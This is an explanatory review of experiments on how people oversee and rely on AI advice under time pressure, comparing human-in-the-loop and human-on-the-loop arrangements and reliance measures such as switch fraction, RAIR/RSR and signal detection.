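# How people decide with AI advice under time pressure: experiments on humans in the loop and on the loop

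## The two arrangements and why time matters

An organisation that lets an AI system take part in decisions that can hurt people usually wants a person to be able to stop the system. There are two common ways to arrange this. With a human in the loop, the AI recommends and nothing happens until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the AI decides and its decision stands unless a person vetoes it in time. The choice matters most in armed conflict, policing and disaster relief. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) points out that people in these settings decide under stress, with too little information or more than they can process in the time they have.

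Behavioural researchers study both arrangements in experiments where a participant sees what the AI proposes or has decided and has some seconds to choose whether to go along with it. A limit on viewing or response time counts as time pressure when it is short enough to change how people decide. Apart from any effect on people's thinking, a deadline also determines what happens when they have not answered.

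### One drone, two arrangements

Christen and colleagues describe a case that shows the difference. A drone that probably carries a bomb is flying towards a sports stadium. The defenders can bring it down with drones that carry net guns, but the bomb is likely to explode when it hits the ground, and people live and work below. An AI system tracks the attacker and predicts its path. It combines this prediction with the positions of the defending drones and population density data to find a crash site where few people would die. An operator sees the AI's choice and the alternatives.

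*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) turned this case into a simulation with 30 seconds for each decision. In one example, the operator chooses between a site with an 83% chance of killing 34 people, one with a 51% chance of killing 87, and one with a 48% chance of killing 92. Multiplying each probability by the number of people gives about 28 expected deaths for the first site and about 44 for each of the others. But deaths are also most likely at the first site, which makes the choice harder.

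When the operator is in the loop, the AI proposes a site and the defending drone waits for her approval. When she is on the loop, the AI picks the site, and the drone acts on that choice unless she vetoes it and picks another. Tolmeijer and colleagues call the expert an adviser in the first arrangement and a decider in the second. A human expert can also fill either role, so researchers can compare how people treat the same advice from a machine and from a person.

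An operator who learns of the crash site only afterwards, or never, is out of the loop. The phrase is also used for operators who are still formally on the loop. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) discuss the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which a person supervising a system has lost track of what it is doing, notices trouble late and cannot respond properly.

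Descriptions of a system can easily leave unclear which arrangement it has. Christen and colleagues write that the operator may confirm the AI's site or veto it, but do not say at that point what happens if she does neither. In a later passage, a busy supervisor fails to check and the AI's choice goes ahead, which suggests that they mean the on-the-loop arrangement. Readers of experiments on human oversight should first look for what happens when the operator does nothing.

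### Levels of automation and two older names

The distinction is much older than current AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, which Tsamados and colleagues reproduce. The levels, slightly shortened, are as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
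|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the human has worked out in full | No advice |
| 2 | Helps to determine the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Helps to determine the options and suggests one, which the human may ignore | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not take | In the loop |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it | On the loop |
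| 7 | Does the whole job and informs the human afterwards | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Does the whole job and informs the human only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to tell the human | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human | Out of the loop |

The two versions of the stadium case are at levels 5 and 6. As worded in Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), level 6 gives the operator "a restricted time to veto". With plenty of time, a veto gives her about as much control as an approval does. As the time shrinks below what she needs to read the map, form a judgement and press the button, level 6 in effect becomes level 7, even though the system's official description hasn't changed.

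Tsamados and colleagues collect several objections from the scale's many critics: the levels lack empirical validation, nobody has given proper guidance on how to apply them in different settings, and they leave out moral responsibility. Dekker and Woods object that the list leaves out the mental work of deciding when and how to intervene. The scale still marks the boundary between approval and veto well, which is all we need to compare the two arrangements. But the objection about mental work still applies, because two systems at level 6 can differ enormously in what the operator sees and how long she has to intervene, and an experiment on one may tell us little about the other.

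In cockpit automation, level 5 is called management by consent and level 6 is called management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals that the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase. The Airbus A320, for example, does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects.

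The second name comes from business. Dekker and Woods trace it to writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the unusually good and bad results. Engineers took up the idea for human-machine systems in the 1970s, with a computer in the assistant's place. As a result, the term has two meanings. EU Drone Port presents a scale from JARUS, a group of drone regulators, on which "manage by exception" means that the machine alerts a human when an issue arises and the human need not watch in the meantime. That is quite close to Taylor's idea, but the stadium operator has a different job, because she receives every decision and has to find the bad ones herself.

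### What silence does

If the operator does nothing before the 30 seconds run out, who dies depends on the arrangement. When the operator is in the loop, the AI's proposal lapses and the bomb flies on towards the stadium. When the operator is on the loop, the defending drone brings the attacker down at the site the AI chose.

A little algebra shows how large this effect can get. Let $q$ be the share of cases that the operator leaves unanswered, and $a$ the share of answered cases in which she accepts the AI's choice. Assume that both are the same in the two arrangements. Then the share of the AI's choices that take effect is:

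- in the loop: $(1-q)a$
- on the loop: $(1-q)a + q$

The difference is $q$, the share of silences. If the operator answers 80 of 100 alarms in time and accepts the AI's site in nine out of ten of those, 72 proposals go ahead in the loop and 92 on the loop. If a shorter deadline means she answers only 60 but still accepts nine out of ten, the number falls to 54 in the loop and rises to 94 on the loop. Someone who counted only the outcomes would conclude that time pressure made people sceptical of the AI in one arrangement and deferential in the other, though the operator's judgement hadn't changed.

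The two arrangements also lead to different mistakes. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, and the unanswered cases are like the rest, then 36 of the 40 unanswered proposals are good and 4 are bad. With a human in the loop, the 36 good proposals lapse, while with a human on the loop, the 4 bad ones go through with no human check.

Which arrangement is better depends on how bad it is to do nothing. With a bomb on its way to a full stadium, inaction is probably the worst option, so letting the AI's choice stand by default looks sensible. If a system proposed to shoot at someone who posed no immediate threat, letting the proposal lapse would do little harm and a wrong shot could not be undone, so the case for requiring approval would be much stronger. The stadium example assumes that people judge the same way whether or not they know that silence counts as consent. They may not, and it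 would take an experiment to find out.

Silence is also hard to interpret afterwards. An operator on the loop who did nothing may have agreed with the AI, looked elsewhere, or been too slow to veto, and the log would look the same in each case. A missing answer from an operator in the loop could be a refusal or a delay. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded participants whose decisions were missing because they had run out of time, so their comparison leaves out the effect of silence.

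A related distinction in aviation is between errors of commission, where someone takes a wrong action, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act when needed. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, argues that as automated systems took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer errors of commission and more errors of omission. Approving a bad crash site is an error of commission, while letting the same site stand is an error of omission, which an operator can make while thinking about something else.

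The person on the loop also needs time to judge how the AI is handling the situation. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, where the process goes wrong, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is in charge is handling the situation badly or is about to. The attacking drone is an anomaly that everybody can see. The operator is looking for an exception, such as an AI that is about to drop the bomb on a crowd, so she has to understand both the situation and the AI's response to it. The longer she gathers evidence, the more accurate her assessment becomes, but the harder it gets to intervene, until it is too late.

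### Four configurations of control

So far the human has done the checking and the AI has been the one to check. Christen and colleagues treat this as one possibility out of four. They distinguish two levels of control within a mission. At the oversight level, a commander chooses among the options for fulfilling the mission. At the operative level, someone carries out the tasks. When rescuers map a disaster area with a drone, the drone's speed and height are operative matters, while the decision to map the area again in the hope of finding more victims belongs to oversight. Either level can have a human or an AI as its main actor:

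- **Configuration A:** a human oversees a human. This is the traditional chain of command.
- **Configuration B:** a human oversees an AI. Most of the debate about "meaningful human control" of weapons and other systems concerns this case.
- **Configuration C:** an AI oversees a human, whom it can advise and whose decisions it can veto.
- **Configuration D:** an AI oversees an AI. In 2023 Christen and colleagues called this a distant possibility and set it aside.

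The main difference between B and C is who decides first. In B the AI picks the crash site and the human may change it. In C the AI only supplies information, such as the predicted flight path, until the human has picked a site. It then steps in if the choice looks clearly wrong. Christen and colleagues propose C as an alternative to B, partly because they worry that in B the human takes the blame for mistakes she could hardly have caught.

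The four configurations don't correspond exactly to the two loops. A person on the loop fits configuration B. But in describing the stadium-drone study, Christen and colleagues place the participants who received recommendations, and so were in the loop, at the operative level, where the human is placed in C. Yet those participants saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, as in B. To know what participants faced, a reader has to check separately who judged first and what happened if the participant did not respond.

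### Reliance, trust and their failures

Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice or letting its decision stand. The operator who approves the proposed site relies on the AI, whatever she thinks of it.

Trust is an attitude, roughly an operator's belief that the AI will help her reach her goal when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Her trust can differ from what she does, and Tolmeijer and colleagues insist on measuring the two separately. An operator may rate the AI as highly capable and still overrule it because she can't bear the site it picked. Another may distrust the AI but approve its site because she has four seconds left and no better idea.

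Overreliance means accepting advice or a decision that is wrong. In an example from Christen and colleagues, the AI sends the drone down over a park because few people are usually there, but the local kindergarten is holding its annual garden party in it. The supervisor is in a hurry and does not check.

Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting advice or a decision that is right. For example, the park really is empty, but the operator moves the crash to a street full of shoppers on a hunch.

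Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence. An operator shows this bias if she can see the children in a camera picture but still goes with the AI because its map shows an empty park. If she has no picture and no other sign of trouble, her reliance on the wrong output is still a mistake, but it is not evidence of automation bias.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm when one would accept equally good advice from a human. For example, an operator shows it if she rejects a site the AI proposes but accepts the same site, with the same numbers, from an experienced officer. Researchers call the reverse preference algorithm appreciation.

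To identify overreliance or underreliance, a researcher needs to know the right answer. That is easy when the AI has miscounted the people in a park, but sensible people disagree about whether an 83% chance of killing 34 people is worse than a 48% chance of killing 92. When an operator must make that choice, a researcher can record whether the operator followed the AI, but not whether the operator should have.

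## Measuring reliance on AI advice

Even when researchers know the right answer, as when the AI has miscounted the people in a park, they can measure an operator's reliance in half a dozen ways. Some of these measures don't distinguish a good operator from a useless one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice and found little consensus on which measures to use.

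### Agreement, switching and error rates

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction counts only the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them as follows:

$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to match the AI}}{\text{decisions with initial disagreement}}$$

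Agreement is easy to record, but some of it is coincidence. An operator who ignores the AI but picks the same site in 70 cases out of 100 has an agreement rate of 70%. The switch fraction removes these cases by counting only decisions where the person initially disagreed with the AI, so the researcher must record a judgment before showing the advice. The denominator can also differ between papers. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction more loosely, as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Someone who disagrees with the AI in 30 cases out of 100 and switches in 15 of them scores 50% on the first definition and 15% on the second.

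When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If an operator thinks there are 40 people in the park, the AI estimates 80 and she settles on 60, the weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group adopted the AI's number and the other half ignored it.

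None of these measures takes into account whether the AI was right. For that, researchers use two error rates:

$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} \qquad \text{underreliance rate} = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

Thirteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. An overreliance rate is hard to interpret without an underreliance rate, because an operator who rejects all of the AI's advice has an overreliance rate of zero.

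### Relative reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that even these error rates mix persuasion with coincidence. An operator who approves a crash in the occupied park may have abandoned a better site because of the AI, or she may have wanted the park from the start. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically, since the AI talked her into the mistake only in the first case. They therefore take a judgment before the advice and leave out every case where it matches the AI's. Two ratios remain:

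$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right advice}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Both equal 1 for someone who always switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right and keeps their own when only they are right. Overreliance here means giving up a right answer for a wrong one, which is narrower than accepting a wrong output. The narrower definition suits studies of the AI's influence, but the wider one is needed to measure how many bad decisions get past a human check.

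Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 crowd workers, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. It was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. The experiment did not include time pressure. One group saw only the classifier's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict.

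| Group | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

The difference in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and the difference in RSR was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR of 71.9% in the group without highlighting to mean that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. This seems too generous, because that group followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time and right advice 29.6% of the time. Its members apparently kept their own answers about seven times in ten, whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlighting, people followed right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice about 30.6% of the time, which at least suggests some ability to tell them apart. A high RSR can simply reflect a reluctance to change answers, and only a comparison with RAIR shows whether it does.

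### What a first judgment does to the decision

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked participants for a judgment before showing them the advice. Asking first changes the behaviour under study. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that people who decided first in earlier experiments overrelied less on AI. Swaroop and colleagues add that these people may also follow good advice less often, because after the effort of deciding alone they may pay less attention to the AI's recommendation.

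A person's first judgment may not stay independent of the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 online participants diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after advice from models trained on synthetic data. The researchers noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the judgments participants gave before seeing its advice. If people gradually start to judge cases as the AI does, their first judgments will differ from its advice less often, and they will have fewer occasions to switch. A count of switches would then miss part of the AI's influence.

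A short deadline creates a more basic problem, because an operator who has 30 seconds and must first choose a site unaided has less time left to consider the AI's proposal. If she is on the loop, asking for her choice first also changes her job, because she now makes the decision that the AI was supposed to make.

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, did not ask participants for a judgment before showing them advice. Their 132 crowd workers sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw advice from a trained image classifier (again from well before 2025) from the start for 192 of the photographs, and classified the other 64 alone. Everyone saw the same photographs in a random order, so the researchers could compare classifications of a given photograph with and without help.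 Participants did better with help, even when the classifier was less accurate than they were.

This design shows how often people in a group would have agreed with the AI anyway, but not which individuals changed their minds. That limitation seems acceptable in experiments with deadlines, because participants get the advice at the moment they would get it in practice.

### Signal detection for a supervisor

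A supervisor's task is to find the AI's mistakes, much as a radar operator's is to find aircraft among the noise. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks like the radar operator's, separates how well a person can tell a signal from noise from how ready she is to report one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to the checking of AI recommendations. The signal is a wrong output. A hit is a wrong output that the supervisor rejects, and a false alarm is a right output that she rejects. Her discrimination is

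$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

The formula assumes that outputs vary in how suspicious they look to the supervisor. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than right ones, but the two kinds overlap. The levels of suspicion for each kind follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At a $d'$ of 0, the curves coincide and she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones.

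An invented example shows what the agreement rate can hide. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two people, X and Y, each check all 100 answers. Rejecting an answer means choosing the opposite one.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 78 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 7 | 17 |
| Total accepted | 85 | 85 |
| Hit rate | 13/20 = 0.65 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
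| False-alarm rate | 2/80 = 0.025 | 12/80 = 0.15 |
| $d'$ | about 2.3 | 0 |
| Correct final answers | 78 + 13 = 91 | 68 + 3 = 71 |

X and Y both agree with the AI 85% of the time. X gets 11 more answers right than the AI alone. Y rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate, and gets 9 fewer answers right than the AI alone.

Response bias describes how suspicious an output must look before the supervisor rejects it. A common measure is the criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})]$, which is positive if she leans towards accepting outputs and negative if she leans towards rejecting them. X has a $c$ of about 0.8 and Y of about 1.0, so both lean towards accepting.

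A bias towards accepting the AI's outputs can be useful when errors are rare and all mistakes are equally bad. If X kept the same $d'$ but had no bias, X would catch 17 or 18 of the wrong outputs instead of 13, but would also reject about 10 right ones instead of 2, so the total number of correct decisions would fall from 91 to about 88. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains how the best threshold depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. If a missed error kills people and a needless veto wastes a minute, the supervisor should reject far more often, even though her share of correct answers will drop.

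*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that research on AI advice concentrates on accuracy and agreement, which don't show whether a design has moved this threshold. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the increase doesn't show that they had become better at judging it. If an AI is right more often than not, people make more correct decisions simply by accepting more of its advice, whether right or wrong.

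Rare errors make $d'$ hard to estimate, because a careful supervisor who sees only a few may catch them all, and $z$ is infinite for rates of 0 and 1. Researchers therefore adjust the rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 1 with $(n-0.5)/n$ and a rate of 0 with $0.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. For someone who catches two wrong outputs out of two, the corrected hit rate is 0.83 by the first method and 0.75 by the second, and this difference alone changes $d'$ by about 0.3.

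### Relying too much or choosing badly

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a puzzle in the literature that Y's result also illustrates. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet most of the mistakes researchers count come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. Y accepted 17 wrong outputs and rejected 12 right ones, which suggests that Y should accept less, but Y would do best to accept everything and finish at 80.

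Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own judgment. They then compare her performance with that of an ideally rational person who has the same information, and split the shortfall into a loss from relying on the AI too much or too little and a loss from poorly distinguishing when to follow it.

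The idea also applies to X and Y if we compare them with a perfect checker. A perfect checker who had to accept 85 outputs would accept the 80 right ones and 5 wrong ones, and finish with 95 correct answers. X and Y therefore each lose 5 correct answers by accepting too many outputs. X loses another 4 and Y another 24 by misjudging which outputs to accept, so a warning to trust the AI less would do little to fix Y's problem.

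### Vetoes, late vetoes and missed deadlines

When a supervisor is on the loop, the AI's decision can stand without any action from her, so recording her choices is not enough to measure reliance. Researchers should also record veto latency (how long after the AI's decision appears the supervisor vetoes it), late vetoes and non-responses.

Veto latency is easy to misread because only vetoes have one, and the deadline cuts off the slow ones. If a supervisor's vetoes take between 5 and 25 seconds, a 15-second deadline will lower her average even though she has not become any faster. The share of wrong outputs she has vetoed by each second is a safer comparison. Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) also point out in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* that a quick response may come from efficient thinking or from premature acceptance. They tested 780 employed adults in Türkiye on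 24 workplace scenarios with AI advice, and recorded response time along with accuracy, confidence, acceptance and changes of mind.

A late veto has the same consequences as acceptance, even though the supervisor noticed the error. Suppose the AI produces 20 wrong outputs, and she vetoes 10 in time, vetoes 4 too late, and does nothing about the other 6. Her hit rate is 0.70 for detection (14 of 20) and 0.50 for prevention (10 of 20). With more time, she might have stopped the four she vetoed late. Her inaction on the other six could mean that she agreed with them or that she wasn't paying attention. A "let it stand" button would help distinguish the two, but it would also give her an extra task.

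When an experiment has a deadline, dropping unanswered cases as missing data can remove the effect researchers are looking for. In the invented figures below, supervisors on the loop face 100 wrong outputs under each deadline.

| Deadline | Vetoed in time | Actively accepted | Unanswered | Overreliance among answered cases | Wrong outputs that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30/90 = 33% | 40% |
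| 10 seconds | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20/60 = 33% | 60% |

A researcher who excludes the unanswered cases will report that the shorter deadline made no difference, even though 50% more errors got through.

Excluding participants for missing deadlines, as Tolmeijer and colleagues did with 47 of their 475, also discards the decisions those people made in time. The remaining sample includes only people who coped with the deadline. If one arrangement loses more people than the other, random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. It is better to keep everyone, report non-responses for each arrangement, and count each non-response according to its effect in that arrangement. A separate analysis of the answered cases can then show how people judged when they responded.

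### When no answer is agreed to be right

Tolmeijer and colleagues chose dilemmas that had divided people in a pretest, and their experts never gave clearly bad advice. In each mission, two of the four recommendations were for the option with the highest probability, and two were for the option with the highest product of probability and number of people. The researchers could therefore measure acceptance, but not overreliance, underreliance or $d'$.

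Participants also gave no judgment before seeing the advice, so the acceptance rates include cases where they would have chosen the same option anyway. With three options, someone clicking at random would match the expert a third of the time. This affects the comparison between the AI and the human expert less, because participants faced similar dilemmas with both, so a difference in acceptance can still show which expert people prefer to follow.

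Researchers can also measure the influence of AI advice on questions that have no right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which deals with personal and moral advice, cites earlier work in which AI advice swayed people's moral judgments even though the advice was inconsistent. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly splitting participants into two equal groups and giving the groups opposite advice on the same dilemma. If 65% choose one option when the AI recommends it and 40% choose it when the AI recommends another, the advice has shifted the choice by 25 percentage points.

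To measure overreliance as well, the researcher could include a site that is worse on every principle, such as one with a 90% chance of killing 95 people when the alternative has a 48% chance of killing 92. An operator who accepts the first site because the AI recommended it has made a mistake whether she cares about the probability of deaths, the number of deaths or the product of the two. But this only tests whether people catch blatant errors, and they may treat advice on a real dilemma differently.

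## Setting a deadline: what time pressure does to reliance on advice

A researcher who wants to put an operator under time pressure has to choose what to limit. A viewing limit removes the evidence from the screen after a few seconds but lets the operator answer whenever she likes. A response limit sets a deadline for each answer. A block limit gives her a fixed time for a whole series of cases, so spending longer on one leaves less time for the others.

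Reliance on AI advice rose somewhat in most of the experiments that varied the time allowed, but the rise was sometimes too small to distinguish from chance, and in some experiments reliance fell. An increase under any of these limits would make sense, because people can read a recommendation in a second or two but need much longer to work out the answer.

These experiments put the human in the loop, and most of them count late answers. The results therefore reflect how people judge under pressure, without the effect of not answering mixed in.

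### Less time to look

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 online participants in the United States whether two photographs showed the same person. Passport officers do the same task, with reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Each participant judged 78 pairs of photographs, in three blocks with viewing limits of 2, 5 and 10 seconds. After the photographs disappeared, participants answered with no time limit, saw a face recognition system's answer, and then answered again. They couldn't see the photographs again, so they had to weigh the system's answer against their memory.

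The advice came from a real neural network from earlier face-matching studies. The network had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers reversed its answers on six pairs that were hard for it, two in each block. This lowered its accuracy to 92.3%, and the researchers told participants that figure.

| Viewing limit | Right before the advice | Right after the advice | Gain | Pairs on which the answer changed |
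|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |

(The pre-advice figures are derived from the averages that Hua and colleagues published.) The advice helped significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10, and it made up for about half of the drop in score caused by the shorter viewing time. But participants would have scored 92.3% in every block if they had always copied the system.

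The paper's title says that time pressure increases reliance, and people did change their answers more often when they had less time to look, partly because they had more wrong answers to change. The published averages imply that participants initially disagreed with the system on roughly 32% of pairs at 10 seconds and 36% at 2 seconds. When they disagreed, they switched to the system's answer a little under half the time at 10 seconds and about half the time at 2 seconds. Much of the extra switching therefore came from more frequent disagreement, and people became only slightly more willing to defer once they disagreed. Hua and colleagues also note that less accurate first answers gave participants more opportunities to switch.

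The results for the six wrong outputs are harder to interpret. Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of them under pressure. They compared how many percentage points the wrong advice lowered accuracy in each block and found no significant difference (p = 0.29). But accuracy on those pairs was already lower under pressure, so participants had fewer right answers to abandon. As a share of those right answers, the loss was 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. That difference looks real, but each participant saw only two wrong outputs per block, too few to show whether people accept more errors under pressure.

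Hua and colleagues had first run the experiment with a different face-matching test and a large sample. The results followed the pattern they had predicted but were not statistically significant. They think the test was too easy, since participants were unexpectedly accurate without help. That is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so the two experiments together support their predictions less strongly than the second alone.

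People with no time limit usually take 5 or 6 seconds to compare two faces, so a 10-second limit puts little pressure on most of them. The block that Hua and colleagues call low pressure is therefore close to an untimed condition.

### A clock on the whole shift

Swaroop and colleagues ran two experiments in which crowd workers played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. A scripted adviser, presented as an AI, recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, always with a short explanation. Depending on their group, participants saw the advice with the puzzle, saw it after giving their own answer, got a random mix of both formats and puzzles without advice, or never received advice.

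In the first experiment, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts. In alternate shifts, the screen showed two timers, one counting down the shift and one counting down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. Participants who saw advice after giving their own answer had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. When the puzzle timer ran out, it only turned red and kept counting into negative numbers. The shifts without timers were also five minutes long, so the researchers varied only how strongly participants felt time passing, not how much time they had.

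Swaroop and colleagues expected timers to make people overrely more on early advice. They counted overreliance as accepting a medicine that was wrong or second best. The rate was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

The likely cause was the experiment's design. Participants who began without timers worked slowly in their first shift, sped up in the next, which had timers, and stayed fast when the timers were removed. Psychologists call this carry-over, meaning that what people experience in one condition changes how they behave in the next. After the first timed shift, the untimed shifts no longer showed how people behave without time pressure. Another result also suggests carry-over. Being among the heavier overreliers in the first shift predicted a participant's behaviour in the other three only if the first shift had timers.

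For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited new participants and gave each a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or without any. Among the 316 people analysed, overreliance on early advice was 41% without timers and 59% with them (p = 0.008).

| Overreliance | Experiment 1, no timers | Experiment 1, timers | Experiment 2, no timers | Experiment 2, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
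| Advice shown with the puzzle | 51% | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 37% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| Random mixture | 59% | 65% | 50% | 44% |

For early advice, the two experiments got fairly similar results for people with timers (56% and 59%) but different results for people without them (51% and 41%), which is where carry-over would have distorted the first experiment. The samples and block lengths also differed, so some of the gap may be chance. Still, the first experiment alone would have suggested that timers make little difference to overreliance.

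Without timers, people who got early advice on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than people who always got it (p = 0.001), perhaps because scarce advice seemed more valuable. With timers, this difference disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that scarcity could not raise it further.

Researchers like to put every participant through every condition because it takes fewer people and cancels out differences between them. With timed tasks, however, the comparison will understate the effect of time pressure if people keep the pace they learned under it. A researcher who can't use separate groups can at least randomise which condition comes first and compare only the first blocks. Carry-over is probably a smaller problem with a viewing limit like that of Hua and colleagues, since a participant used to hurrying still gets ten seconds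 of evidence when the block provides ten seconds. She could still carry over a habit of deferring to the system.

### A deadline for each answer

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared the pressure of a deadline with that of the threat of losing money. The first version of the paper had "improves" in its title instead of "influences". The change was warranted, because the current version reports mostly harm.

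Haduong and Smith gave 302 crowd workers in the United States the hotel-review task that Schemmer and colleagues had used, again with a support vector machine that was right on only half of the chosen reviews. Participants judged each review, saw the advice and judged again. They did eight reviews under each of three pay schemes:

- **Bonus:** 50 cents for each right answer.
- **Penalty:** the same bonus, and a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer.
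- **Deadline:** the bonus only for right answers within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, and the rest saw a short justification that ChatGPT had written in January 2025. The prompt gave ChatGPT the verdict to justify, so the justification could be just as fluent when the verdict was wrong.

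With the deadline, participants took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 without it, so they hurried more than they needed to. Accuracy fell. In the group with ChatGPT's justifications, both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios fell significantly. People switched to correct advice less often when they had been wrong (RAIR), and they kept their own correct answers less often when the advice was wrong (RSR). Both ratios also fell in the group with highlighted words. In the group without explanations, RSR fell but RAIR barely changed.

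Haduong and Smith conclude that time stress made people rely more on the AI. One participant said they "just went with it" in the timed cases. But the ratios don't quite fit that explanation. Someone who simply relied more on the AI would switch more often to both right and wrong advice, so RAIR would rise and RSR would fall. If both fall, people have become worse at choosing when to switch. Across all groups in the researchers' statistical models, there was a credible drop in RSR under pressure and no clear change in RAIR, so people may have both relied somewhat more on the AI and become somewhat worse at choosing when to switch.

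The ratios are based on few reviews. Under each pay scheme, a participant saw four reviews with right advice and four with wrong advice. People without help do little better than chance on this task, so only about two of each four counted towards a ratio. Haduong and Smith also did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons.

The penalty led participants to spend 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Thinking longer doesn't help much on a task where most people have little idea what to look for.

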